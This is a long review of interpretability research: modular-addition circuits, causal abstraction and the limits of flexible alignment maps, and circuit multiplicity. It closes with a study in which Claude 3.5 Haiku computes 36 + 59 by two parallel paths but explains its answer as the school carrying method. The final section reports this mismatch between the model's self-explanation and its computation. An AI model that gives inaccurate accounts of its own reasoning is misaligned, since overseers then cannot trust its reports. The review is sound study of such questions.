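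Zhong and colleagues thought these extra circles mattered little for the final answers. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues found that the circles changed the scores considerably. In the supposed pizza network they studied most closely, the clock formula accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in the scores and the pizza formula for 86 per cent, so a researcher who looked only at the outputs would have called it a clock network.

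They also explained how the middle layer doubles the direction, which earlier work had established only by trying all the inputs. Each neuron applies a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. If θ is the angle for a + b and γ the angle for c, the neurons together approximate

∫ ReLU[cos(θ/2 + φ)] · cos(γ + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(θ − γ)

with φ running once round the circle. Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle under the curve, much as a student approximates an area by adding strips. The error was between 3 and 5 per cent, depending on the frequency.

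### Evidence for different algorithms

Zhong and colleagues proposed two tests to distinguish the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm. The first compares how the scores change after a small shift in the point for a with how they change after the same shift in the point for b. The two effects are identical in a pizza, because averaging treats the points alike, but generally differ in a clock. Their similarity was 99 per cent in the example of a pizza and 33 per cent in the example of a clock. The second test measures whether the score of the correct answer depends on the difference between a and b, which should happen only in a pizza.

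As the influence of attention gradually increased, networks switched from pizzas to clocks, though some seemed to combine the two and others used neither. Only about a third of the one-layer networks that learned the task arranged the numbers in clean circles. The other arrangements included lines and looping three-dimensional curves. This was strong evidence against universality, since small changes in design produced different procedures for the same task.

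Work on permutations, or ways of reordering a set of objects, seemed to add another procedure. There are 120 ways to reorder five objects, and the network has to predict the result of one reordering followed by another. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), which uses the same task, points out that the test questions contain only new combinations of permutations seen in training, so a network can generalize only by learning the rule.

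Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda argued in 2023 that networks solve this task by a generalized version of the clock. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the same setup and found instead that neurons sort permutations into cosets, which are equal-sized classes such as "all the reorderings that put object 4 first".

One kind of neuron tracks whether a reordering takes an even or an odd number of swaps. Others help determine which object ends up in which position. For example, one such neuron assigns a number to the class of each of the two reorderings being combined, and the numbers cancel if and only if the combined reordering puts object 5 in position 1. There are 25 pairs of object and position, and together they identify the combined reordering.

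Stander and colleagues had to do extensive work to find out why the two teams had interpreted the same model so differently, and they ran experiments on the network's internals to check their account. They concluded that it is very hard to be confident of an interpretation, even for a small network and a well-understood task.

### One approximate remainder procedure

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that all these mechanisms are versions of a single procedure. They started from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits a large remainder problem into smaller ones. If n is a product of numbers that share no factors, the remainders from dividing by each of those numbers determine the remainder from dividing by n.

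The paper's example is n = 91, which is 7 × 13. If an answer leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it must be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, 23, 36 and so on. Each list is a coset, and only 10 is on both. The paper prints the second condition as modulo 3, a misprint for modulo 13.

A circle can exactly represent a coset if its frequency shares a factor with n. On the twelve-hour clock, f = 3 puts 2, 6 and 10 at the same point, and f = 4 puts 2, 5, 8 and 11 at the same point. Only 2 belongs to both groups, so these two circles are enough to find the answer to 5 + 9. But most experiments use a prime n, such as 59, for which no circle puts two numbers at the same point.

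McCracken and colleagues therefore defined an approximate coset, which contains numbers that are close together on a circle. Let d be the step that takes a number to the next point on the circle for frequency f. If f and n share no factor, d is the number for which f · d leaves a remainder of 1 on division by n. (If they do share one, both are first divided by their greatest common factor.) An approximate coset around c is the set

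{c − k₁d, …, c − d, c, c + d, …, c + k₂d}

with all numbers modulo n, where k₁ and k₂ set how far it extends on either side. With n = 12 and f = 5, the step is 5, because 25 leaves 1. The nearest neighbors of 2 on that circle are 7 and 9, so {9, 2, 7} is an approximate coset.

In the proposed procedure, a network uses several frequencies and has neurons at each one that respond to different approximate cosets. The network adds up the support for each answer across frequencies. The correct answer belongs to the active set at every frequency, while a wrong answer is usually missing from some of these sets.

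It needs few frequencies. Suppose a network picks m of them at random. The right answer then beats every wrong one by more than a fraction δ of the maximum score, with probability at least ρ, if

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

An even chance of a lead of one tenth requires four frequencies when n = 59 and only eight when n is a hundred times larger, because the number required grows with the logarithm of n.

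The evidence covers transformers with both kinds of attention and plain networks without attention, each with one to four layers. In the plain networks, McCracken and colleagues could replace neurons with simple waves and keep perfect accuracy. The number of frequencies grew roughly as the logarithm of n, whether or not n was prime. With n = 66, which has several factors, networks used frequencies that give exact cosets more often than others, as expected if they were approximating the theorem.

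This is good evidence that the networks have a lot in common, but the theory has limits. It assumes that each neuron follows a wave of a single frequency. This assumption fits the first layer well, especially in wide networks, but later layers of transformers also need the products of waves that the clock uses. The theory also doesn't predict how many neurons a network needs for each frequency. The simplest networks, with one layer and no trainable placement of the numbers, learn all the frequencies, about n/2 of them, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why other designs learn so many fewer. They did not train networks on permutations, and the link to Stander's cosets rests on the similarity of the two accounts.

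Part of the unity also comes from the definition. Any wave is positive over a continuous stretch of its circle, and a continuous stretch is an approximate coset. So any neuron that follows a wave and passes on only positive values must respond to an approximate coset, whether it belongs to a clock or a pizza. McCracken and colleagues call their procedure a template that leaves room for different implementations, and compare it to a search algorithm that programmers can write with different data structures. Zhong's team counted the different implementations as different algorithms. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how finely to divide algorithms.

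### The shape of the representations

Some of the disagreement is about facts. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the values that enter the neurons of the middle layer for every pair of numbers. These values would form a circle if the network had already added the angles, and would fill a disc if it had averaged the points.

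They found discs in both kinds of transformer, including the clock network that Zhong's team published. A network that received the two points side by side, without averaging them, formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut. A disc is a flattened image of a torus, so they regard all the designs as sharing one family of shapes. They conclude that the clock representation "does not occur naturally in practice".

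That conclusion is too broad for the evidence, which comes only from networks with n = 59. The evidence also concerns the input to the middle layer, whereas Nanda and colleagues had found the added angles in that layer's output. Yip's team had shown that a network can average the points first and still finish with scores close to the clock formula. The two kinds of transformer also remained measurably different, most clearly on Zhong's test of whether a and b have the same effect. The discs do rule out the strict division in which one kind of network averages and the other never does.

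Work from 2026 mostly supports the view that these networks share a core of waves. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how frequencies compete inside each neuron during training. The frequency that starts strongest and best aligned grows fastest and drives out the others, so the random starting weights determine which frequencies a network ends up with. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports single-frequency neurons in a generalized version of the task. *Assign and Add* (2026) describes a network that learned more complicated arithmetic and contained a neuron almost identical to one predicted for modular addition.

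*Beyond Neural Collapse* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) partly explains why circles are so common. It compares a circle with the arrangement that keeps all the answers as far apart as possible, which for n = 97 needs 96 dimensions instead of two. The larger arrangement separates the answers slightly better, but weight decay, which is commonly used in training to discourage large weights, penalizes it much more. The theory covers only a single circle, while trained networks usually combine several. The exact shape of the wave may matter less than how often it repeats, since *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that idealized networks built from square waves also reach perfect accuracy as they become wide enough.

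### What each description can predict

Whether two of these networks do the same thing depends on how detailed the description is, as it did for hunger in people and octopuses. But with the networks, researchers can check which differences matter for which predictions.

| Prediction | Description it needs |
|---|---|
| The answers of a fully trained network | The task alone |
| Roughly how many frequencies a network with trainable placement of the numbers will use | The shared procedure |
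| Which pairs of numbers go wrong after someone removes some of the circles | Clock or pizza, and the frequencies that remain |
| Which wrong answers come closest | The way the neurons combine the two numbers |
| How many neurons the network can lose | How the work is spread over the neurons |

We can predict that a network with perfect accuracy will answer 14 to 5 + 9 modulo 23 without knowing whether it uses the clock or the pizza algorithm. The difference between the algorithms matters when the networks make errors. When Zhong and colleagues cut their pizza network down to a single circle, its accuracy fell to zero for particular differences between the two numbers being added, while the accuracy of their clock network did not depend on the difference. With three circles left, only the clock network still answered everything correctly. Both networks do use approximate cosets, but knowing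 that would not have been enough to predict these results.

The near misses need a finer description too. In the networks that He and colleagues analyze, each neuron gives a noisy signal and the noise mostly cancels in a kind of majority vote. The remaining noise adds support for the answers 2a and 2b, which have no special status in the clock formula. For 5 + 9 modulo 23, these are 10 and 18.

Two networks that use the same procedure can respond very differently to damage. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks for n = 31 with 256 neurons in the layer they studied. Ordinary training concentrated the work in the equivalent of about 154 neurons. Giving every neuron an equally strong learning signal spread the work over about 254. Both versions used the same waves and answered nearly all the test questions correctly.

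| Test | Concentrated | Spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons removed, most damaging first, before accuracy fell below 50% | 23 | 61 |
| Share of neurons removed, smallest weights first, with accuracy still above 90% | 62% | 20% |
| Passes through the data needed to learn subtraction | 640 | 1,540 |
| Passes through the data needed to learn multiplication | 1,800 | 1,940 |

The spread-out network kept working better when important neurons were removed. The concentrated network had many nearly idle neurons, which an engineer could delete without hurting its performance and which helped it learn subtraction. Learning addition first did not help the spread-out network learn subtraction faster than a new network, which needed 1,410 passes. Someone who had only the description of the procedure could not have known any of this.

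Multiplication doesn't use the same waves as addition. A new network learned multiplication in 1,200 passes, faster than either of the two networks that already knew addition. The two networks were therefore alike in whether practice at addition helped them learn multiplication.

Researchers therefore can't test the universality hypothesis until they specify how detailed a description the networks must share. A description of the task alone fits every network that adds correctly, while one that includes every weight fits only a single network. At an intermediate level of detail, the evidence from modular addition suggests that networks share the use of waves at several frequencies, at least in the designs researchers have examined most. An engineer could reasonably expect to find such waves in a new network of this kind, but would have to examine it to learn which frequencies it uses or how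 much damage it can take.

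## Matching an algorithm to a network: when does a higher-level description hold?

Someone who says that a network adds by moving round circles is claiming that an algorithmic-level description is true of it. Some philosophers have doubted that such descriptions tell us anything about a physical system. Putnam, who proposed in 1967 that mental states are functional states, later turned against the idea. According to Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Putnam argued that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine with a limited list of states and rules for moving between them. Searle (2002), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, the text of a 1990 address, argued similarly that some pattern in the movements of a wall's molecules has the same structure as the word processor WordStar, so by the usual definition the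 wall is running WordStar.

The usual definition of running a program was what philosophers call the simple mapping account, on which a system runs a program if someone can pair the system's physical states with the program's states so that the changes match. As *Computation in Context* (2024) states the condition, if the program goes from state m₁ to state m₂, a system in a state paired with m₁ must go into a state paired with m₂.

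A traffic light program goes from red to green to amber and back to red. A rock warming in the sun is never in exactly the same state twice, so its states at four successive minutes, r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄, are all different. If we pair r₁ and r₄ with red, r₂ with green and r₃ with amber, the rock meets the condition. But the rock has nothing to do with traffic lights, and the program's steps come entirely from how we chose the pairs.

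Chalmers replied that implementing a program constrains a system much more than this, because a program also determines what would have happened in other circumstances. If the traffic light has a pedestrian button, the program specifies what happens when someone presses it at each stage, and the list for the rock has no entry for that. Chalmers also required the system's parts to correspond to the program's parts, with matching causal relations between them. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answered that over a finite period every open system still implements a program's trace, the record of one run. But a trace covers only the run that took place, and the complete record of a network's arithmetic is a poor explanation for the same reason.

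According to *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, most philosophers who replied to Putnam and Searle added conditions on what counts as implementation. A forum post, *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, instead appeals to computational complexity and dismisses mappings that merely list a computation's steps.

If a mapping this loose were enough for networks, we would learn nothing about a network from the claim "we found the algorithm". But researchers can test the kind of condition that Chalmers added more easily in a network than in a rock, because they can pause the network partway through a calculation, change any activation and watch what happens.

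### Swapping a value between two runs

Causal abstraction is a formal relation that holds when interventions on a simple model and matching interventions on a detailed system have matching effects. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain how to test for it with a network that adds three digits, a, b and c. The test has four steps:

1. Write the hypothesis as a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. Here the model computes S = a + b and then answers S + c.
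2. Choose a place in the network and state how the activations there correspond to values of S.
3. Run the network on a base input and on a source input. Then run the base input again, but copy in the activations at the chosen place from the source run. This is an interchange intervention.
4. Make the same change in the causal model and compare the two answers.

With base input (1, 2, 3) and source input (4, 5, 6), S is 3 in the base run and 9 in the source run. Copying the 9 into the base run changes the model's answer from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. A network that stores a + b at the chosen place will also answer 12.

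Unfortunately, a network that adds in a different order can pass this test too. Suppose that the network first computes b + c, and that the chosen place holds that sum. The copied value is then 11, and the network answers 1 + 11 = 12. A different source input separates the two:

| Source input (base is 1, 2, 3) | Network that adds a + b first | Network that adds b + c first |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6 | 9 + 3 = 12 | 1 + 11 = 12 |
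| 4, 5, 9 | 9 + 3 = 12 | 1 + 14 = 15 |

The two networks agree whenever a and c change by the same amount between the base and the source. Researchers therefore use many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = (pairs where the network's answer after the swap equals the model's) / (all pairs tested)

Over all pairs of inputs with digits from 0 to 9, the network that adds a + b first scores 100 per cent, and the other scores 6.7 per cent.

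A good score is better evidence than a probe provides. A probe is a small model trained to read a variable off the activations, and it can find information that the network never uses. Swapping activations can change the answer only if later steps depend on what was swapped. Geiger and colleagues tried the method on two networks trained to judge the logical relation between two sentences. One, based on the language model BERT, got 88 per cent of a difficult test right, and its activations partly matched a tree-shaped causal model of the logic. The other, a simpler network, got 46 per cent, and the researchers found no such structure in it.

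Networks seldom store each variable in separate neurons. Suppose one neuron holds S + c and another holds S − c. For the base input (1, 2, 3) they hold 6 and 0, and for the source input (4, 5, 9) they hold 18 and 0. Copying the first neuron's source value into the base run would change both S and c to 9, while copying the second's would change nothing. But half the sum of the two neurons is S and half their difference is c. A researcher can therefore convert the base values to S = 3 and c = 3, replace the 3 for S with 9, and convert back. The neurons then hold 12 and 6, and the network should output 12.

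Researchers call a reversible conversion like this an alignment map. Apart from a change of scale, this one rotates the axes by 45°. A method called distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to look for a rotation under which swaps produce the answers that the causal model predicts. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses causal abstraction with linear maps like this one to argue that the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts by ordinary base-10 addition.

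### When any map is allowed

The definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any reversible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task can be perfectly aligned with any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, which may be endless, as all strings of text do.
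- The activations in each layer still identify the input exactly.
- In each layer, every possible answer has some pattern of activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons, in a suitable order, to fit the algorithm's steps.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

The second and third assumptions matter most. Since the activations identify the input, a map can recover a, b and c from them and calculate a + b, even if the network never calculates that sum. After the swap, the map has to convert the new value back into activations that lead the network to the predicted answer, and the third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The algorithm is then in the map, just as the traffic-light program was in the list of pairs.

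Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, point out that this is a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's and Searle's. Unlike the rock, the networks can meet Chalmers' condition about what would happen in other circumstances, because the swaps change their answers as the algorithm predicts.

A proof that such a map exists doesn't mean that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps on real networks. In their first task, a network receives two pairs of items and should answer yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no otherwise. They tested whether a small three-layer network followed the algorithm that compares the items in each pair and then compares the two results. With rotations, accuracy was much lower in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network held the two comparisons.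 With flexible non-linear maps, accuracy was almost perfect in every layer. Flexible maps also scored more than 80 per cent on untrained networks with random weights, where guessing would score about 50 per cent.

The second task used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million weights. Each sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends with words like "Kristi gave it to", so the right continuation is Juana. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the models with 160 million weights or more learned the task, but flexible maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and aligned it perfectly when the weights were random. The largest model began to succeed at the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map scored almost perfectly on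 that model from the start of training. The scores for rotations rose roughly as the model's ability did.

These results go beyond the theorem, because an untrained model doesn't satisfy the fifth assumption. It has no procedure for choosing the right name, so the perfect score must come from training the map.

Geiger, Harding and Icard say that Sutter and colleagues found the maps strikingly difficult to identify. Of the three algorithms tested on the first task, that is true only of the one that copies the first item and does everything else in one step. Its accuracy stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map. The more important limitation is that the maps for the name task failed on sentences with names that were not in their training data. Those maps had apparently learned particular names rather than a general variable for their order.

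### Many explanations of one small network

Even without flexible maps, several explanations can fit the same network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One way to calculate it is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether only the first is true, then whether only the second is true, and return true if either check succeeds.

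The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to search exhaustively for circuits, and they found 85 that computed the function perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, or 45,543 in total. They then started from the algorithms and tested two of the 56 formulas that a network of this depth could implement. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each of the two formulas.

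A single physical arrangement fits several procedures, which is the reverse of multiple realizability. Even complete knowledge of the parts, tested by intervention, may therefore not be enough to determine which procedure the network uses.

The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Networks that learned several functions at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. In a much larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

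These totals overstate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even when they place the same algorithm in different neurons. Someone who only wants to know which algorithm the network uses can ignore many of those differences, but not the fact that two different formulas both had perfect scores.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a later paper from the same group, shows with a small example that choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem. Two components, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Either component alone reproduces the system's behavior, so there are two smallest circuits. Interventions on single components rule out both circuits. If the input is 1 and a researcher sets A to 0, the real system still outputs 1 because of B, but the circuit with only A outputs 0. The circuit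 with only B fails the corresponding test, which leaves the circuit that contains both components.

Researchers have since looked for the same problem in language models. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for one simple task, copying the item that followed an earlier occurrence of a sequence. The circuits' connections differed between common and rare copied words, and even between repeated extractions with similar words. Yet the circuits worked on one another's inputs. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared achieved at least 99 per cent of a circuit's performance. This suggests a single mechanism that many different lists of connections can adequately describe. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable analysis choices and found circuits that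 could not replace one another. Researchers therefore have to test whether a difference between circuits matters.

How fine-grained a description is also affects what it captures. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of large components stay much the same across inputs, but also across unrelated tasks, while circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but vary with the input.

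### Restrictions on the map

The most common defense against the theorem is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations, which the theorem does not cover. Most researchers already do this. But the restriction assumes that networks store their variables linearly, and some small networks that repeat sequences do not. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable stored non-linearly in a large pretrained language model, which gives the restriction some support.

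Linear maps can mislead too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a Pythia model for a rule that no model that has learned English follows: masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. But with a linear map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, copying the supposed variable from a sentence about a woman into one about a man made the model give "are" a higher probability than "is".

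The trick works because the activations contain two unrelated directions. Position along one depends on the subject's gender, and a push along the other changes the verb from singular to plural. The map joins them, so a difference in gender becomes a push toward a different verb. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They prove that a linear map can produce one if the two directions are not parallel and the activations form two groups along the first direction, each narrow enough relative to the distance between them. Rotations can also produce one, under stricter conditions.

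They found another in a case where the variable was plausible. Llama-3.1-8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers with over 99 per cent accuracy, might be expected to have a variable for carrying the one. If it does, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64, which involves a carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations did not produce this change, but the slightly more flexible map did. Yet when the researchers deleted the two dimensions the map found, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Deleting two random dimensions left it at about 99.1 per cent. The model may have compensated for the damage, but the result suggests that it hardly used those dimensions for addition.

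Another proposal is to penalize complicated maps. In the experiments on names, simpler maps began to work as the model learned the task, which suggests that a simple map is more likely to reflect what the model does. But nobody has a principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers argued over the same trade-off for probes and never settled it. The map behind the rule about gender was also fairly simple, so a penalty might not have excluded it.

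Testing a map on new inputs can reveal that it memorized names, but only if those inputs differ enough from the ones used in training. The parasite features passed tests on held-out examples because those examples were of the same kind as the training examples.

Méloux and colleagues also consider accepting several explanations and judging them by their usefulness. Physicists do this with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. By this standard, the map from gender to verbs is useful for controlling verbs, but it would still mislead anyone who wanted to know how the model chooses verbs without intervention. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) takes a related approach by checking whether interpretations are equivalent instead of looking for a unique one.

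### Explanations that predict new cases

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but distinguish the claim that a network implements an algorithm from the claim that the algorithm explains the network, which people often confuse. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm whenever some map makes the interventions match, because someone could then, at least in principle, use the map to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But such an implementation may explain very little. They hold that a good explanation also helps people predict the system's behavior in situations they have not observed, including after further training.

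They illustrate this with a child who does the matching task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. Suppose we think the child succeeds by comparing the shapes, comparing the faces and then comparing the two results. If the child can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we should expect the child to succeed when arrows replace the faces. A child who failed might have a way to detect matching faces, but not the general procedure we proposed.

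An algorithm can be used to predict how a network handles new inputs only if the network connects those inputs to the same internal variables. This is more likely when the map between the algorithm and the network relies on structures the network uses. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Huang and colleagues, who located variables with linear maps and used them to predict how models would perform on new versions of a task. For example, if a model checks whether a price lies between two numbers, it should not matter whether the price is in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

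This also explains the problem with an unrestricted map. To extend it to a new name, a researcher would need to know the algorithm's prediction for that name and adjust the map to fit. The map would then match the algorithm whatever the network did on its own, so researchers could not use it to tell when the network was about to make a mistake.

### How far claims about real models are at risk

The theorem seriously threatens only claims that depend on very flexible maps, and few claims about real models do. Parasite features are a more practical problem, because they arise with maps close to those researchers normally use. A high interchange intervention accuracy shows that a researcher can control the model's answers through a particular set of activations. The researcher needs further evidence to show that the model uses the proposed variable itself.

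Some checks are easy to run. Researchers can repeat the search on an untrained copy of the model, or with a variable the model has no reason to use, and distrust the method if the scores are just as high. They can also delete what they found and see whether the model gets worse at the task. The account of the clock network passes this kind of test, since removing its five frequencies reduced accuracy to chance. The 2021 study of sentence logic had a partial control, because the same search found nothing when run on the network that did the task badly.

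Intervening on random neurons, the usual control, is a weaker test than it looks. Yavuz (2026, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*) selected 12 neurons in a small language model answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 activations with their values from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect. The neurons seem to have supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed for any answer, and there was no sign that they carried information about the particular city.

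Claims that name particular parts of a model are more open to challenge than claims about its general procedure. In a second experiment, Yavuz used questions whose answers depend on an intermediate step, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the villain, Scar. Copying the values of 12 neurons from a run on the simpler question about the hero usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. Among the questions where the whole group had this effect, two subsets with no neuron in common could each produce it in 3 of 10 cases for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for a third. In those cases, it would be wrong to describe either subset as the only neurons that could produce the effect.

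A failed search is hard to interpret too, because it usually shows only that the kinds of map researchers tried did not find the variable, not that the model lacks it. Searches using rotations found no carry variable in Llama, and the one found with the more flexible map was probably spurious. But as Sutter and colleagues point out, the model may still store the carry in a non-linear form.

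## How a language model adds 36 and 59: what it says and what it computes

The search for a carry variable in Llama started with the addition method taught in schools and was an attempt to find signs of it in the model. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic instead started by tracing how a model answered a single sum, 36 + 59. They then asked the model how it had found the answer.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, to add 36 and 59. It answered 95. When they asked for a brief explanation, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. The features they had found in the model suggest that it used a different method.

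### Two paths to 95

The model works on the size of the sum and on its last digit at the same time:

1. Some features respond to the last digit of each number, and others to its approximate size.
2. On the last-digit path, a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activates features for sums that end in 5.
3. On the size path, a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60" activates a feature for sums near 92.
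4. Together, the two results favor 95.

The last-digit path adds 6 and 9 modulo 10, as on a clock face with ten hours, and gets 5. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate of 92 is enough to pick out 95 rather than 85 or 105. The estimate only has to be within 5 of the right answer. The model doesn't have to carry a digit, because the estimate is already based on both whole numbers.

The feature for 6 and 9 acts like an entry in an addition table, and a short piece of algebra shows why the model needs such entries. A feature adds up its inputs and responds if the total passes a threshold. If the first number contributes u and the second contributes v, then

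[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]

Suppose a feature adds a contribution from each number and responds when the total is above a threshold. If it responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because those two pairs use the same four contributions and at least one of their totals must be above the threshold too. No such feature can therefore detect "the sum is 5" in one step from the two numbers. The model first needs features for particular combinations, and it seems to have memorized the addition table for single digits, as many people do.

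The researchers checked these paths by changing them. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which keeps the tens digit of the original sum but ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. By the same pattern, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

The model also uses the table entry for 6 and 9 outside arithmetic problems. In one citation, it had to supply the year of volume 36 of a journal whose volumes count from 1959. The same feature was active, and replacing it with the one for 9 and 9 changed the model's answer from 1995 to 1998.

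### What the graph leaves out

Neurons in a language model usually respond to many unrelated things, so Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for the model's layers of neurons. It has 30 million features, many of which stand for something a person can recognize, and only a few are active at a time. For a given prompt, an attribution graph shows which features are active and how much each contributes to the others and to the answer. The researchers then remove the features that contribute little, group similar ones by hand and label the groups.

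The substitute model imitates the original imperfectly, and its errors appear in the graph as nodes that nobody can interpret. It also copies the original's attention patterns without explaining them. The graph omits features whose inactivity mattered. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and they say that even the successes capture only a small fraction of the mechanism.

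Addition is unusually easy to study because the researchers could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plot when each feature responded. They still made mistakes when they labeled features using only examples of ordinary text. They thought the feature for 6 and 9 was for sums ending in 5, because a 5 usually came next.

Changing the two paths changed the answer roughly as the graph predicted, which is good evidence that both contribute to it. The evidence that the model did not also carry a 1 is weaker, because it depends on finding no such step in an incomplete graph.

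Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the model produced the answer, but not how it produced the explanation. When they repeated the analysis on the conversation in which the model explained itself, they found the same features behind the 95. They think the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process as training adjusted its weights. This is plausible, but a graph of the explanation itself would be better evidence.

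### Whether the explanation is false

A defender of the model could complain of a level mismatch. People who say they carried the one when adding 36 and 59 do not describe their neurons either, and nobody calls them wrong for that. They are reporting a procedure, which they may really have followed, on paper or in their head. Failing to find a neuron for carrying would not refute their report.

The complaint fails because the two-path account also describes a procedure. It describes which intermediate results the model computed and how it combined them, and the model's own explanation is presented as a description of the same things. The two accounts are therefore at the same level, and they differ on how the model computed the tens digit.

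They don't disagree about everything, however:

| Description of how the model got 95 | Fit with the graph |
|---|---|
| It added the two numbers | True, but equally true of any correct method |
| It used the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5 | Supported |
| It carried a 1 and added it to 3 and 5 | No sign of this step |
| It followed the method that schools teach | Not for this answer |

Part of the model's explanation is therefore true at a coarse level, but the explanation is probably false at the level of detail the model gave. It is still correct as mathematics, because it accurately describes the school method, a different process that turns 36 and 59 into 95.

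The difference affects which mistakes someone should expect from the model. A reader who believed the explanation would look for mistakes in sums that require carrying, as when a child forgets to carry the 1 and answers 85. The two-path procedure could also fail where there is nothing to carry. For example, if one path estimated 31 + 52 as 89 and the other correctly gave a last digit of 3, the model would answer 93 instead of 83.

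A person's report is more accurate here, but it also leaves out finer details. Someone who has just explained the carrying can seldom explain how they knew that 6 + 9 is 15. The psychologist George Miller similarly observed in 1962 that people can give their mother's maiden name at once, but when asked how they came up with it, they can usually say only that it just came to them.

### When people misreport their reasons

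People answer much more readily when someone asks why they chose a job or dislike an acquaintance. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that these answers don't come from observing the process either. They thought people name a cause that seems plausible given their general ideas about what causes such choices. The answer is right when the real cause is noticeable and is the kind of thing people expect to matter, but they considered this a coincidence.

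Their best-known evidence comes from a shop, where they asked 52 passers-by to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical. From left to right, 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent of the shoppers chose them. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

Nisbett and Wilson also drew on an experiment by Stuart Valins and Alice Ray, who showed slides of snakes to people who were afraid of them and played sounds that the participants took to be their own heartbeats. The sounds sped up before electric shocks but not for the snakes. These participants later went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who had heard the same sounds but knew they were irrelevant. Yet they did not report being less afraid of snakes. In most of the similar studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, behavior or bodily responses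 changed while people's reports about their feelings did not. Questionnaires may be less sensitive than measures of behavior or bodily responses, so this is weaker evidence than the stocking experiment.

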